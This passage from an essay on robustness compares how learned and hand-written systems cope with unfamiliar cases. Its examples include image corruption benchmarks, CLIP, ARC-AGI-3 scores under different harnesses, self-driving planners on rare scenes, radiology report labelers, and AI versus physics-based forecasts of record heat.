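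For each kind of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a network's error rates at the five strengths and divided the total by AlexNet's, because some kinds of damage are harder than others. A score of 57 means the network made 57% as many errors as AlexNet. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 57 for changes in brightness, 66 for fog and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

These scores add together the results at all five strengths, so a steady decline and a sudden one can produce the same score, as they would for the two classifiers in the fog example.

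Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much accuracy each network lost when photographs were damaged. ResNet-50 made about half as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%. On damaged ones, its error rate rose slightly more than AlexNet's, with a relative score of 105 against 100. Years of better designs had therefore raised accuracy but barely changed how much accuracy networks lost on damaged photographs. Larger networks that combine more features did better, and the best one tested, ResNeXt-101, scored 80.

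Their second test comes closer to Parnas's complaint that software can behave differently in nearly identical cases. They made sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changed slightly from one frame to the next, for example by sliding one pixel to the side. These were ordinary changes, not designed to fool a network. When the scale changed, ResNet-18, a smaller network, gave different answers for 15.6% of pairs of neighboring frames. At that rate, its answer would change nearly five times over one sequence, although the object stayed the same.

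Some remedies helped only with the fault they addressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier research in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types, which resembles the patching Parnas saw in expert systems. Other remedies helped more broadly. One training method was meant to protect networks against deliberately crafted images. Attackers had since defeated it, but it still reduced the changes of answer by 41% on a smaller version of the test. It made the network less sensitive to small changes in an image, which helped with natural changes too.

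Methods that make networks more accurate on artificially damaged images, such as photographs with simulated fog, often don't help consistently on new photographs from other sources. Results on artificial damage therefore can't replace tests on natural variation.

### Predicting the loss

Recht and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly predicted a classifier's accuracy on the new ImageNet images:

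new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A classifier with 80% accuracy on the original images should get about 68.6% on the new ones. If a new training method produces a classifier with 80% on the original images and 75% on the new ones, it is 6.4 points above this baseline. Taori and colleagues (2020) called this gain effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, though they fitted the baseline on a logarithmic scale.

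Effective robustness alone doesn't make a method useful, because a method can gain it while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Suppose a method reduces a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original images and from 68.6% to 62% on new ones. The formula predicts 57.5% on the new images for a classifier that scores 70% on the original ones, so this one has gained 4.5 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images, which here is a loss of 6.6 points. Few of the 204 models they tested had gains of both kinds, and none had large gains of both kinds.

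In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how widely such a formula holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to much older statistical methods, and tested them on many kinds of shift, including artificial fog, satellite photographs from later years, and wildlife pictures from automatic cameras in new places. When they plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points usually fell close to a straight line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

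The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which replaces each accuracy with the matching point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift lowers every model by 1 on this scale, a model at 97.7% falls to 84%, losing about 14 points, while a model at 84% falls to 50%, losing 34.

The fit was very close for most shifts. R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line, was 0.996 for the second ImageNet, 0.990 for artificial fog and 0.984 for the satellite photographs. The satellite test counts accuracy only in the region of the world where a model does worst. For the wildlife pictures, R² was 0.881 for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that had not.

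The relation did not hold in a test on breast cancer. Models learned to detect tumors in small patches of tissue on slides from some hospitals, and the shifted test used slides from another hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed the tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, or chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, or training on deliberately altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

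A hospital that chose among those models by their accuracy on familiar data could have bought one that kept all of its accuracy on the hospital's own slides or one that was useless on them. The chest X-ray networks that Zech and colleagues tested had a milder version of the same problem.

The relation can even reverse, so that the models most accurate on familiar data do worst on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which do not help with the task, can be enough to cause this. They found that shortcuts can cause it too.

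Even a nearly perfect line describes many models under one shift. An engineer can use it to predict how much accuracy a new model will lose in artificial fog, but it doesn't show how one model's accuracy changes as the fog thickens. The results of Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that losses are predictable in many settings, but they don't establish that losses are gradual.

### Training on a wider variety of images

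The ImageNet classifiers in the early tests had all learned from a single collection, which left open whether the losses in accuracy came from learning itself or from too little variety in the training images. OpenAI's CLIP offered a way to check because it learned from a very large, varied set of images and the text that accompanied them. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image with a written name for each category and picks the closest match. It can do this without labeled examples of the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

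*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) tested CLIP on seven datasets that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

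Radford and colleagues then trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labeled photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy rose 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. It lost 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet (a set of everyday objects), 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers. It improved significantly only on the second ImageNet, the set that most resembles the original. CLIP lost most of its effective robustness. They said they did not have a confident explanation for this.

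The written categories also let CLIP use each test set's own labels. Two of the video sets have broader categories than ImageNet, such as "person". Earlier researchers had counted an ImageNet classifier as detecting a person if it answered baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. CLIP could use the word "person" directly. Adapting the categories to each set raised effective robustness by an average of 5 points, with most of the gain on a few sets.

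Later experiments suggest that the variety of CLIP's data mattered more to its robustness than the captions did. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models trained on ImageNet photographs and their captions with ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs without captions. On most natural shifts the two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. This supports the argument that examples help to the extent that they vary.

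*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on shifts other than natural ones. Radford and colleagues warned that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns that occur in both its training data and the test. A system trained on a vast range of images may also find sketches easy because sketches were among them. That is an advantage in use, but it makes sketches a weaker test of how the system copes with something new.

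### Small changes to a question

This difficulty is even greater with language models, because outsiders usually can't check what was in their training text. The early evidence on them was mixed. In 2021 Radford and colleagues cited research that found pretraining improved relative robustness at judging whether a text was positive or negative, and other research that found little effective robustness at answering questions.

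Testers don't need to know the training text if they start from a question that a model answers correctly and change something that should not matter. For example, the question might be "A baker has 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are left?" Testers can reword it, add typing errors, or change the numbers to 31 and 17. Changing the numbers is especially useful because a model that had memorized the original would still answer 15.

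A common objection to high benchmark scores is that they don't show failures on easy variants like these. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in 10 versions, and gets 95% of the 1,000 answers right. Its 50 mistakes might all come from 5 questions, in which case it is reliable on the other 95. Or it might get one version wrong on each of 50 questions because of a trivial change, in which case it is brittle on half of them. The average is the same in both cases, so testers need to report how many questions a model answers correctly in every version.

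The usual reply, that such failures become rarer as models improve, assumes that models improve evenly across different versions of a question. If each of 10 versions independently has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, the model will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time, and cutting the chance to 0.5% for every version lowers that to about 5%. But if developers train a model on the usual wording of popular tests, its average score could rise while its answers to unusual wordings stay the same.

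### Games with no instructions

Rewording a question leaves the kind of task familiar. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of machine reasoning, tried to make the task itself new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that fixed sets of problems had become vulnerable to overfitting as developers' training data came to target them. The new test therefore uses small interactive games that a system has to figure out as it plays, to find out whether it can adapt to "unknown unknowns".

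The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it what the colors represent, what the actions do or how to win. It has to try actions, work out the rules from what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People with no instructions solved all 135 environments.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Each level's score is the ratio of the baseline's actions to the system's actions, squared and capped at 100%. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. So an overall score of 25% might come from solving a quarter of the levels as efficiently as a good human player, or from solving all of them in twice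 as many actions.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and a revision in April put it at 0.50%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, almost four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the result that doubled that score in September. The most recent figure is in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize published on December 4.

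| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard harness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Faisal |

### The same model with and without its reasoning

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to pass it each new screen of a game and carry out the action it chooses. The scores in the table come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Between moves, this harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. If the model spends a long time working out why a block moved but doesn't write down the reason, it has to work it out again.

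ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, although ARC Prize can't read it. When the record of a game becomes too long, the adapter condenses the older part instead of cutting it off. With these changes, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. Faisal reports similar gains for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with its adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

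Whether the model keeps its reasoning matters far more than how much reasoning it does. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than its best result on the standard harness. Its scores on the standard harness also varied erratically with reasoning effort, at 35.2% with none, 17.5% with low and 38.6% with medium.

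Scores from different harnesses shouldn't be compared, because the harness makes such a difference, but people have often compared them. TNW admits that its own coverage set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. A similar problem may affect OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which introduced the two settings in July. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with the official 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold increase, and a tripling fits better with the 13.3% that Sol had scored on ARC Prize's public games, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The 38.3% is therefore probably for the public games, whereas the 7.8% is for a set that ARC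 Prize does not publish.

François Chollet, a cofounder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for this test, because they can fail on unfamiliar games. In a result from the launch, Opus 4.6 with a harness written by hand for one game scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues built a more general harness, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program and check it against what happens. They report about 99% on the public games, but ARC Prize has not verified this.

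The higher scores seem more informative about whether a system can learn rules nobody taught it. The games were equally new on both harnesses, so the difference comes from how much the model could remember. The lower scores also help show how well a system copes with different working conditions, since GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower when the surrounding software changed but the games did not.

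### All or nothing

ARC Prize found that a frontier model that has learned how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as a person, which it calls a "binary-like pattern". It had expected systems to need many more actions than people to solve new games. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

This is impressive, but it is not graceful degradation. If the system comes to understand a game all at once or not at all, a score of 62.7% may average games it played very well with games in which it made little progress. The average is then a poor predictor of how it will do on the next game. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

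The rapid rise also raises the question of how unfamiliar the games still are. Anthropic could not have trained Opus 4.6 on the test, which was still unpublished, but Opus 5 came after the test's format was public. According to The Decoder, Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it used the actual ones.

Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Witness, provides a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as two other leading models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

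The Witness result supports the objection about hidden failures, at least for unusual combinations of rules. Because it concerns games, it is only indirect evidence about reworded questions or typing errors. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better on the same puzzles.

The reply also has some support. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes using Fable 5.2 before its release. He still found areas where it fell well behind people, but he wrote that this unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, not a systematic test on variants of solved problems.

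The scores for new games show that failures on unfamiliar tasks have become much rarer, but not that every kind of failure becomes rarer as the average failure rate falls. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored about 20 times as much, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on the Witness game with the less familiar combination of rules.

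## Hand-written and learned systems tested on the same unfamiliar cases

Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game with an unfamiliar combination of rules, but that result can't show whether a hand-written program would have done better. The results on foggy photographs can't show this either, because every classifier in those tests had learned from examples.

To compare the two approaches, researchers have to test both on the same unfamiliar cases and see whether the gap between them widens or closes. Suppose a set of rules scores 90 on familiar cases and a learned system scores 95. If the rules score 60 on unfamiliar cases and the learned system scores 80, learning has helped most on unfamiliar cases, as Denning expected. If the rules score 80 and the learned system scores 70, the learned system was better only on familiar cases. Researchers have run such comparisons in driving, medical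 text and weather forecasting.

### A formula for following the car ahead

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go, once other software has located the road and the traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator that recreates scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In each 15-second scene, the planner controls one car and simulated traffic reacts to it. The planner earns up to 100 points for progress, safe distances, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, and usually gets none if it causes a collision.

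The simplest hand-written planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is more than 20 years old. It follows the center of a lane and sets the car's acceleration with one formula:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed and s is the distance to the vehicle ahead. People choose the maximum acceleration a, the target speed v₀, the safe distance s* and the exponent δ by hand. Suppose a is 1 m/s², v₀ is 15 m/s, s* is 20 m and δ is 4, and the car is traveling at 10 m/s. With 40 m of clear road it speeds up at 0.55 m/s². With 20 m it brakes gently, at 0.2 m/s², and with 10 m it brakes at 3.2 m/s². Although the formula is hand-written, it responds smoothly to any gap without anyone listing the distances in advance, so it isn't brittle like the pneumonia rule that needed all three signs.

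Dauner and colleagues extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It considers 15 paths, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and simulates each for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed. It then picks the path that does best on traffic rules, progress and comfort. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

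The learned planners had trained on recordings to predict the path a human driver took. When tested at driving on 1,118 ordinary scenes, they scored between 50 and 72, while the hand-written planners IDM and PDM-Closed scored 77 and 92. The learned planners were much better at prediction. PDM-Open, for example, scored 86 for matching the human driver's path, against 38 for IDM. But when PDM-Open had to drive, its small errors accumulated until it left the road. Human drivers seldom drift toward the edge of the road, so the recordings probably contained few examples of how to recover. A learned planner can therefore create its own distribution shift by steering into positions its training data hardly covered.

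The test may also have favored rule-based planners. PDM-Closed ranks its paths with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score, and it outscored a replay of what the human drivers did, which got 80. The simulator also gave every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other vehicles. Dauner and colleagues acknowledged that rule-based planners were still hard to deploy on real roads, and that the study had not tested any planner in new towns or new types of scene.

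### Eighty rare situations

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) tests hand-written and learned driving planners on the same unfamiliar scenes. Its benchmark, interPlan, alters scenes from nuPlan by adding traffic cones, crashed cars, or pedestrians who step out at a bus stop. It has ten scenes each of construction zones, accidents, jaywalkers, parked cars to edge around, and parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane, plus 30 that require lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary scenes.

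| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | Rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | hand-written | 77 | 31 |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | hand-written | 75 | 31 |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 10 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 4 |

Both kinds of planner did badly on rare scenes. The hand-written planners averaged 81 on ordinary scenes and 35 on rare ones, and the learned planners averaged 61 and 15. The hand-written planners led by about 20 points both times, but their proportional lead was larger on rare scenes, where they kept 43% of their ordinary-scene score and the learned planners kept 24%.

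Part of the hand-written planners' lead came from not attempting the task. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it never reached the target lane, but it still scored 62 on the lane-change scenes because it drove comfortably and hit nothing. IDM with a lane-change rule reached the right lane 52% of the time, but avoided collisions in only 80% of those scenes. Without the lane-change scenes, the average gap between the two kinds of planner falls from 20 points to about 10, and two learned planners, PDM-Open and DTPP, score higher than both versions of IDM.

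The accident scenes were the clearest case of a missing rule. DTPP was the only planner to score any points there, with 18, because it once changed lanes before reaching the crashed cars. It combines a program that generates possible paths with a learned function that rates them. GC-PGP and Urban Driver, the two lowest scorers, produce a path directly. In the jaywalker scenes, a refinement had made the rules worse, which resembled the patching that Parnas complained about. IDM scored 66 and its successor PDM-Closed only 48, partly because PDM-Closed looks just two seconds ahead when choosing its speed.

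Hallgarten and colleagues also explain why they built their scenes by hand. When they searched ordinary recordings for scenes on which PDM-Closed scored below 60, they found 51. In 20 of these, the simulator had started the car in an impossible position or made an object appear suddenly in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic behaved absurdly, for example by running a red light. More than half of the planner's apparent failures were therefore faults in the test. Building scenes by hand avoids this problem, but the benchmark then contains only difficulties that its designers thought of.

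*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds 80 scenes to interPlan by combining ten starting situations with eight kinds of interaction. The scenes were meant to be difficult but recoverable, and to show differences between planners. Such a benchmark is good for ranking planners, but its scores do not estimate how often a planner would fail on a real road.

### A language model that gives orders to the rules

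Language models are trained on text about accidents, construction zones and jaywalkers, so they might supply the knowledge that both kinds of planner lacked. Hallgarten and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they trained language models on 600 ordinary scenes to output the car's path as a series of points. These models scored between 16 and 22 on the rare scenes, worse than PDM-Closed and most of the other hand-written and learned planners that scored above 20.

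In the second, the language model chose one of up to five behaviors every second: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then worked out the exact path. With the small model Llama-7B, this hybrid scored 53, 11 points more than PDM-Closed alone. It reached the correct lane in 43% of the lane-change scenes, where PDM-Closed never had, but avoided collisions in 87% of them, compared with 100% for PDM-Closed. With a larger Llama model the hybrid scored 48, and with GPT-3.5 it scored 40, slightly less than PDM-Closed alone. It often switched between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck.

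These language models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The hybrid's division of work is more informative. The language model made the choices that depend on general knowledge, such as whether to go around an obstacle, and the rules handled the steering and braking.

Dauner and colleagues had found something similar with a different hybrid. When a learned component adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's steering controller does not use, the score stayed at 92. The score fell to 58 when the component adjusted the whole path. *Mosaic* (2026) is a more recent framework for combining rule-based and learned planners.

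### Word lists for radiology reports

Researchers who want to train a network on chest X-rays need to know which images show pneumonia, and the radiologists' written reports usually contain the answer. A labeler is a program that reads each report and records which conditions it mentions. The rule-based CheXpert labeler, as *CheXbert* (2020) explains, searches for words from a large hand-made list for each condition, then applies rules to the grammar of the sentence to decide whether the mention is positive, negative or uncertain. "No evidence of pneumonia" should come out as negative, and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as uncertain. If a radiologist describes the condition in words that aren't on the list, the labeler will miss it.

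CheXbert, a neural network that learned from a combination of automatic labels and expert annotations, outperformed the rule-based CheXpert labeler. The best version that had learned only from reports labeled by hand did at least as well as the rules. *CheXpert++* (2020) describes a network that learned only to copy the rule-based labeler and matched it 99.81% of the time on new reports. But a clinician who reviewed cases where the two differed preferred the network's label in 59%, preferred the rules' label in 28%, and thought both wrong in 13%.

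A network trained to copy a set of rules can improve on them by giving an oddly worded sentence that the rules misread the label that similar sentences usually got. The case for learning predicts this kind of generalization, but the gain was small. The two programs differed on about 19 labels in 10,000. If the reviewed cases were typical, only the network was right on about 11 of those 19, and only the rules were right on about five.

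The network trained on the same collection that supplied its test reports, whereas people had developed the CheXpert rules on a separate, private collection. The comparison therefore supports learning when developers can collect examples from the place where the labeler will be used, but it is weaker evidence of how either program would perform at a third hospital. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) suggests that rules may struggle with complicated or badly written sentences, and that a network trained for one labeling task may adapt poorly to a new type of report. It proposes a large language model that labels reports from instructions alone, without a word list or training on labeled reports.

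The ranking also depends on the definition of a correct label. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) compared labelers by how well they recovered the labels of the X-ray images themselves. These can differ from the text of the report, because a radiologist may not mention a condition that everyone already knows about. Labelers were scored by F1, which combines the share of a labeler's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect labeler. On the same reports, the rule-based CheXpert labeler and the learned labeler CheXbert did about equally well. VisualCheXbert, another learned labeler, scored 0.73, while the next best approach scored 0.55.

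### Equations and record-breaking weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a program called HRES, which divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates step by step how air, heat and moisture move between them. People wrote HRES, as they write expert systems, but it relies on physical laws instead of specialists' advice about particular kinds of cases. Those laws apply at any temperature, including temperatures no forecaster has seen. HRES is most like an expert system where people have had to choose approximate formulas for processes too small for its cells, such as turbulence near the ground.

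In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) compared HRES with three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which learned mainly from 1979–2017 data in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They counted a case as unfamiliar if it broke the 1979–2017 record for its place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 such heat records over land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

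Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three networks forecast wind better. On record-breaking weather, which was unfamiliar to the networks, HRES beat all of them at almost every range. The same reversal occurred in 2018.

The networks generally forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. If the record is 38 °C and a network's forecasts level off near that value, they will be about 1 degree too cool on a 39-degree day and 4 degrees too cool on a 42-degree day. Accuracy degrades gracefully, but the forecasts are worst on the most dangerous days. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas physical laws impose no such ceiling.

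### When the best single forecast is too cool

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, think that much of this result came from comparing two different kinds of forecast. The networks were trained to minimize squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 36 °C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 42 °C. A network that has learned these odds perfectly will forecast the average, 37.2 °C, and never 42 °C. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it might well forecast 42 °C.

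A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. HRES beat one version of GraphCast on the records of 2020 even though that version had received further training on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year. Unfamiliarity therefore probably isn't the only reason the networks underestimated the records.

Scoring only the days when a record was broken also favors a program that forecasts a record every day, because its false alarms aren't counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore added tests that count false alarms or select days based on the forecasts, and HRES still performed better.

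*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three networks on weather records set in 2022. HRES tended to do best when only the record-breaking days counted, but the networks generally did better on scores that emphasize extremes and also penalize false alarms. The networks' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

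One of these scores penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. If the record is 38 °C, the penalty is 1 point for forecasting 37 when the temperature reaches 39, and 3 points for forecasting 39 when it reaches 37. A city deciding whether to open cooling centers would probably want misses penalized more heavily. Biegert and colleagues also found that the systems differed more in whether their forecasts were consistently too high or too low than in how well they distinguished extreme days from ordinary ones. A statistical correction can often fix forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

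### Forecasts that state the odds

Weather services deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the chance of a record is about 20%. Newer networks can produce ensembles too, but Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with records because they had learned from the same historical data.

Wessel and colleagues tested this on heat that occurred in 2022. They compared two Google networks, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, both in its original form and with a statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.7 for a record that occurs therefore scores 0.09.

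| System | Cut in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Actual records per record expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics ensemble with correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The learned models' lead over the physics ensemble did not shrink on records, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues would have predicted. WeatherGen's lead grew from 16% for the hottest tenth of conditions to 21% for records. The corrected ensemble, a simple hybrid, missed about as few records as the networks did, partly because it forecast too many.

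The result depends on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues first used the European Centre's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. Another estimate, ERA5, often disagrees with it about extremes. For 2022, one contains 795,818 records and the other 622,799, with only 317,268 in common. Measured against ERA5, the networks' lead over the physics ensemble mostly disappeared, and at some times of day the physics ensemble was better at forecasting records. Wessel and colleagues then used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and WeatherGen by 7%, so the networks were still ahead, but by less than half their original lead.

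Their study covers one year and one variable, and they say it doesn't rule out problems with extrapolation. Results for storms are mixed. Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of 90% of the tropical cyclones of 2025 better than the physics ensemble did, but was still weak on their intensity, among other things. *TCBench* (2026) reports that global physics models and global networks are both unlikely to predict intensity well, because they work with coarse data, and that networks trained specifically on extremes do much better. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that networks forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. *WP-MIP* (2026) plans a common test of physics-based, learned and hybrid models,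 though its single year will contain few rare events.

NeuralGCM is a deeper hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses neural networks for the rest. In Wessel and colleagues' tests on temperatures well above the ground, it beat physics-based forecasts at most levels of heat, but its lead on record temperatures was not statistically significant. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) found that the model simulated mid-latitude storms about as well as physics-based climate models. It did noticeably better when the test included years from its training data, so even with the equations, the learned part still depended somewhat on familiar examples.

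### Where the written knowledge ran out

The hand-written systems held up best where people had written down a relation between quantities. The IDM formula gives a sensible response to a gap between cars that nobody tested, and the equations in HRES can produce a temperature nobody has recorded. The CheXpert labeler is much closer to the expert systems of the 1980s, because it recognizes only the phrases on its list. Its results fit what Ornstein, Smith and Suchman said about stated knowledge, but they overlooked that a general law also covers cases its author never imagined.

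A general formula still depends on its assumptions, and IDM assumes that the vehicle ahead will eventually move. Behind a crashed car, it stops safely and then waits forever. All its numbers are within the normal range, and more precision would not help. The formula lacks the knowledge that crashed cars stay where they are, which people find too obvious to mention. Here the critics of Strategic Computing were right about rules, but most of the learned planners failed the same scenes because their training recordings contained few or no accidents.

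The way a system learned also mattered. The single-number weather networks and the ensemble networks learned from much the same history, but they had different training goals and did very differently on records. The driving results are less clear. DTPP, which learned to rate possible paths, did better on the rare scenes than GC-PGP and Urban Driver, which produce a path directly, but no better than PDM-Open, which also produces a path directly. A poor result for one learned system is therefore weak evidence against learning in general, just as a poor result for the CheXpert word list is weak evidence against physics-based models.

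The form of the input probably explains some of the remaining differences in results. In nuPlan, the planners received exact positions and speeds, and were scored by a formula that a programmer could build into the planner. A weather model likewise works with measured quantities that appear directly in its equations. A radiology report is written in ordinary language, and nobody has a formula for what a sentence means. Hand-written driving rules therefore did well in tests where the hardest part for rules, recognizing what is on the road, had already been done.

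## Whether rule-based systems failed visibly

The driving and weather scores measure how often a system goes wrong, but not whether anyone could have noticed at the time. The complaint that learning replaces visible failures with silent ones is right only if people could usually tell when older, hand-written programs had failed.

In *The State of the Art*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) describes a familiar kind of visible failure. If a programmer drops a comma or misnumbers a line, the program crashes and leaves a string of incomprehensible error messages. The computer can detect a missing comma without any information about what the program is for. But a payroll program with no such errors will pay somebody for 900 hours in one week unless a programmer has written a rule against it.

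### A car with measles

In the best-known story about brittle expert systems, someone runs a program for diagnosing skin diseases on a rusty car, and it diagnoses measles. The earliest printed version seems to be in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), where Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that such a program "might decide" that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. They didn't name a program or describe an actual run. They were illustrating their claim that expert systems perform well up to the edge of their knowledge and then "fall off precipitously".

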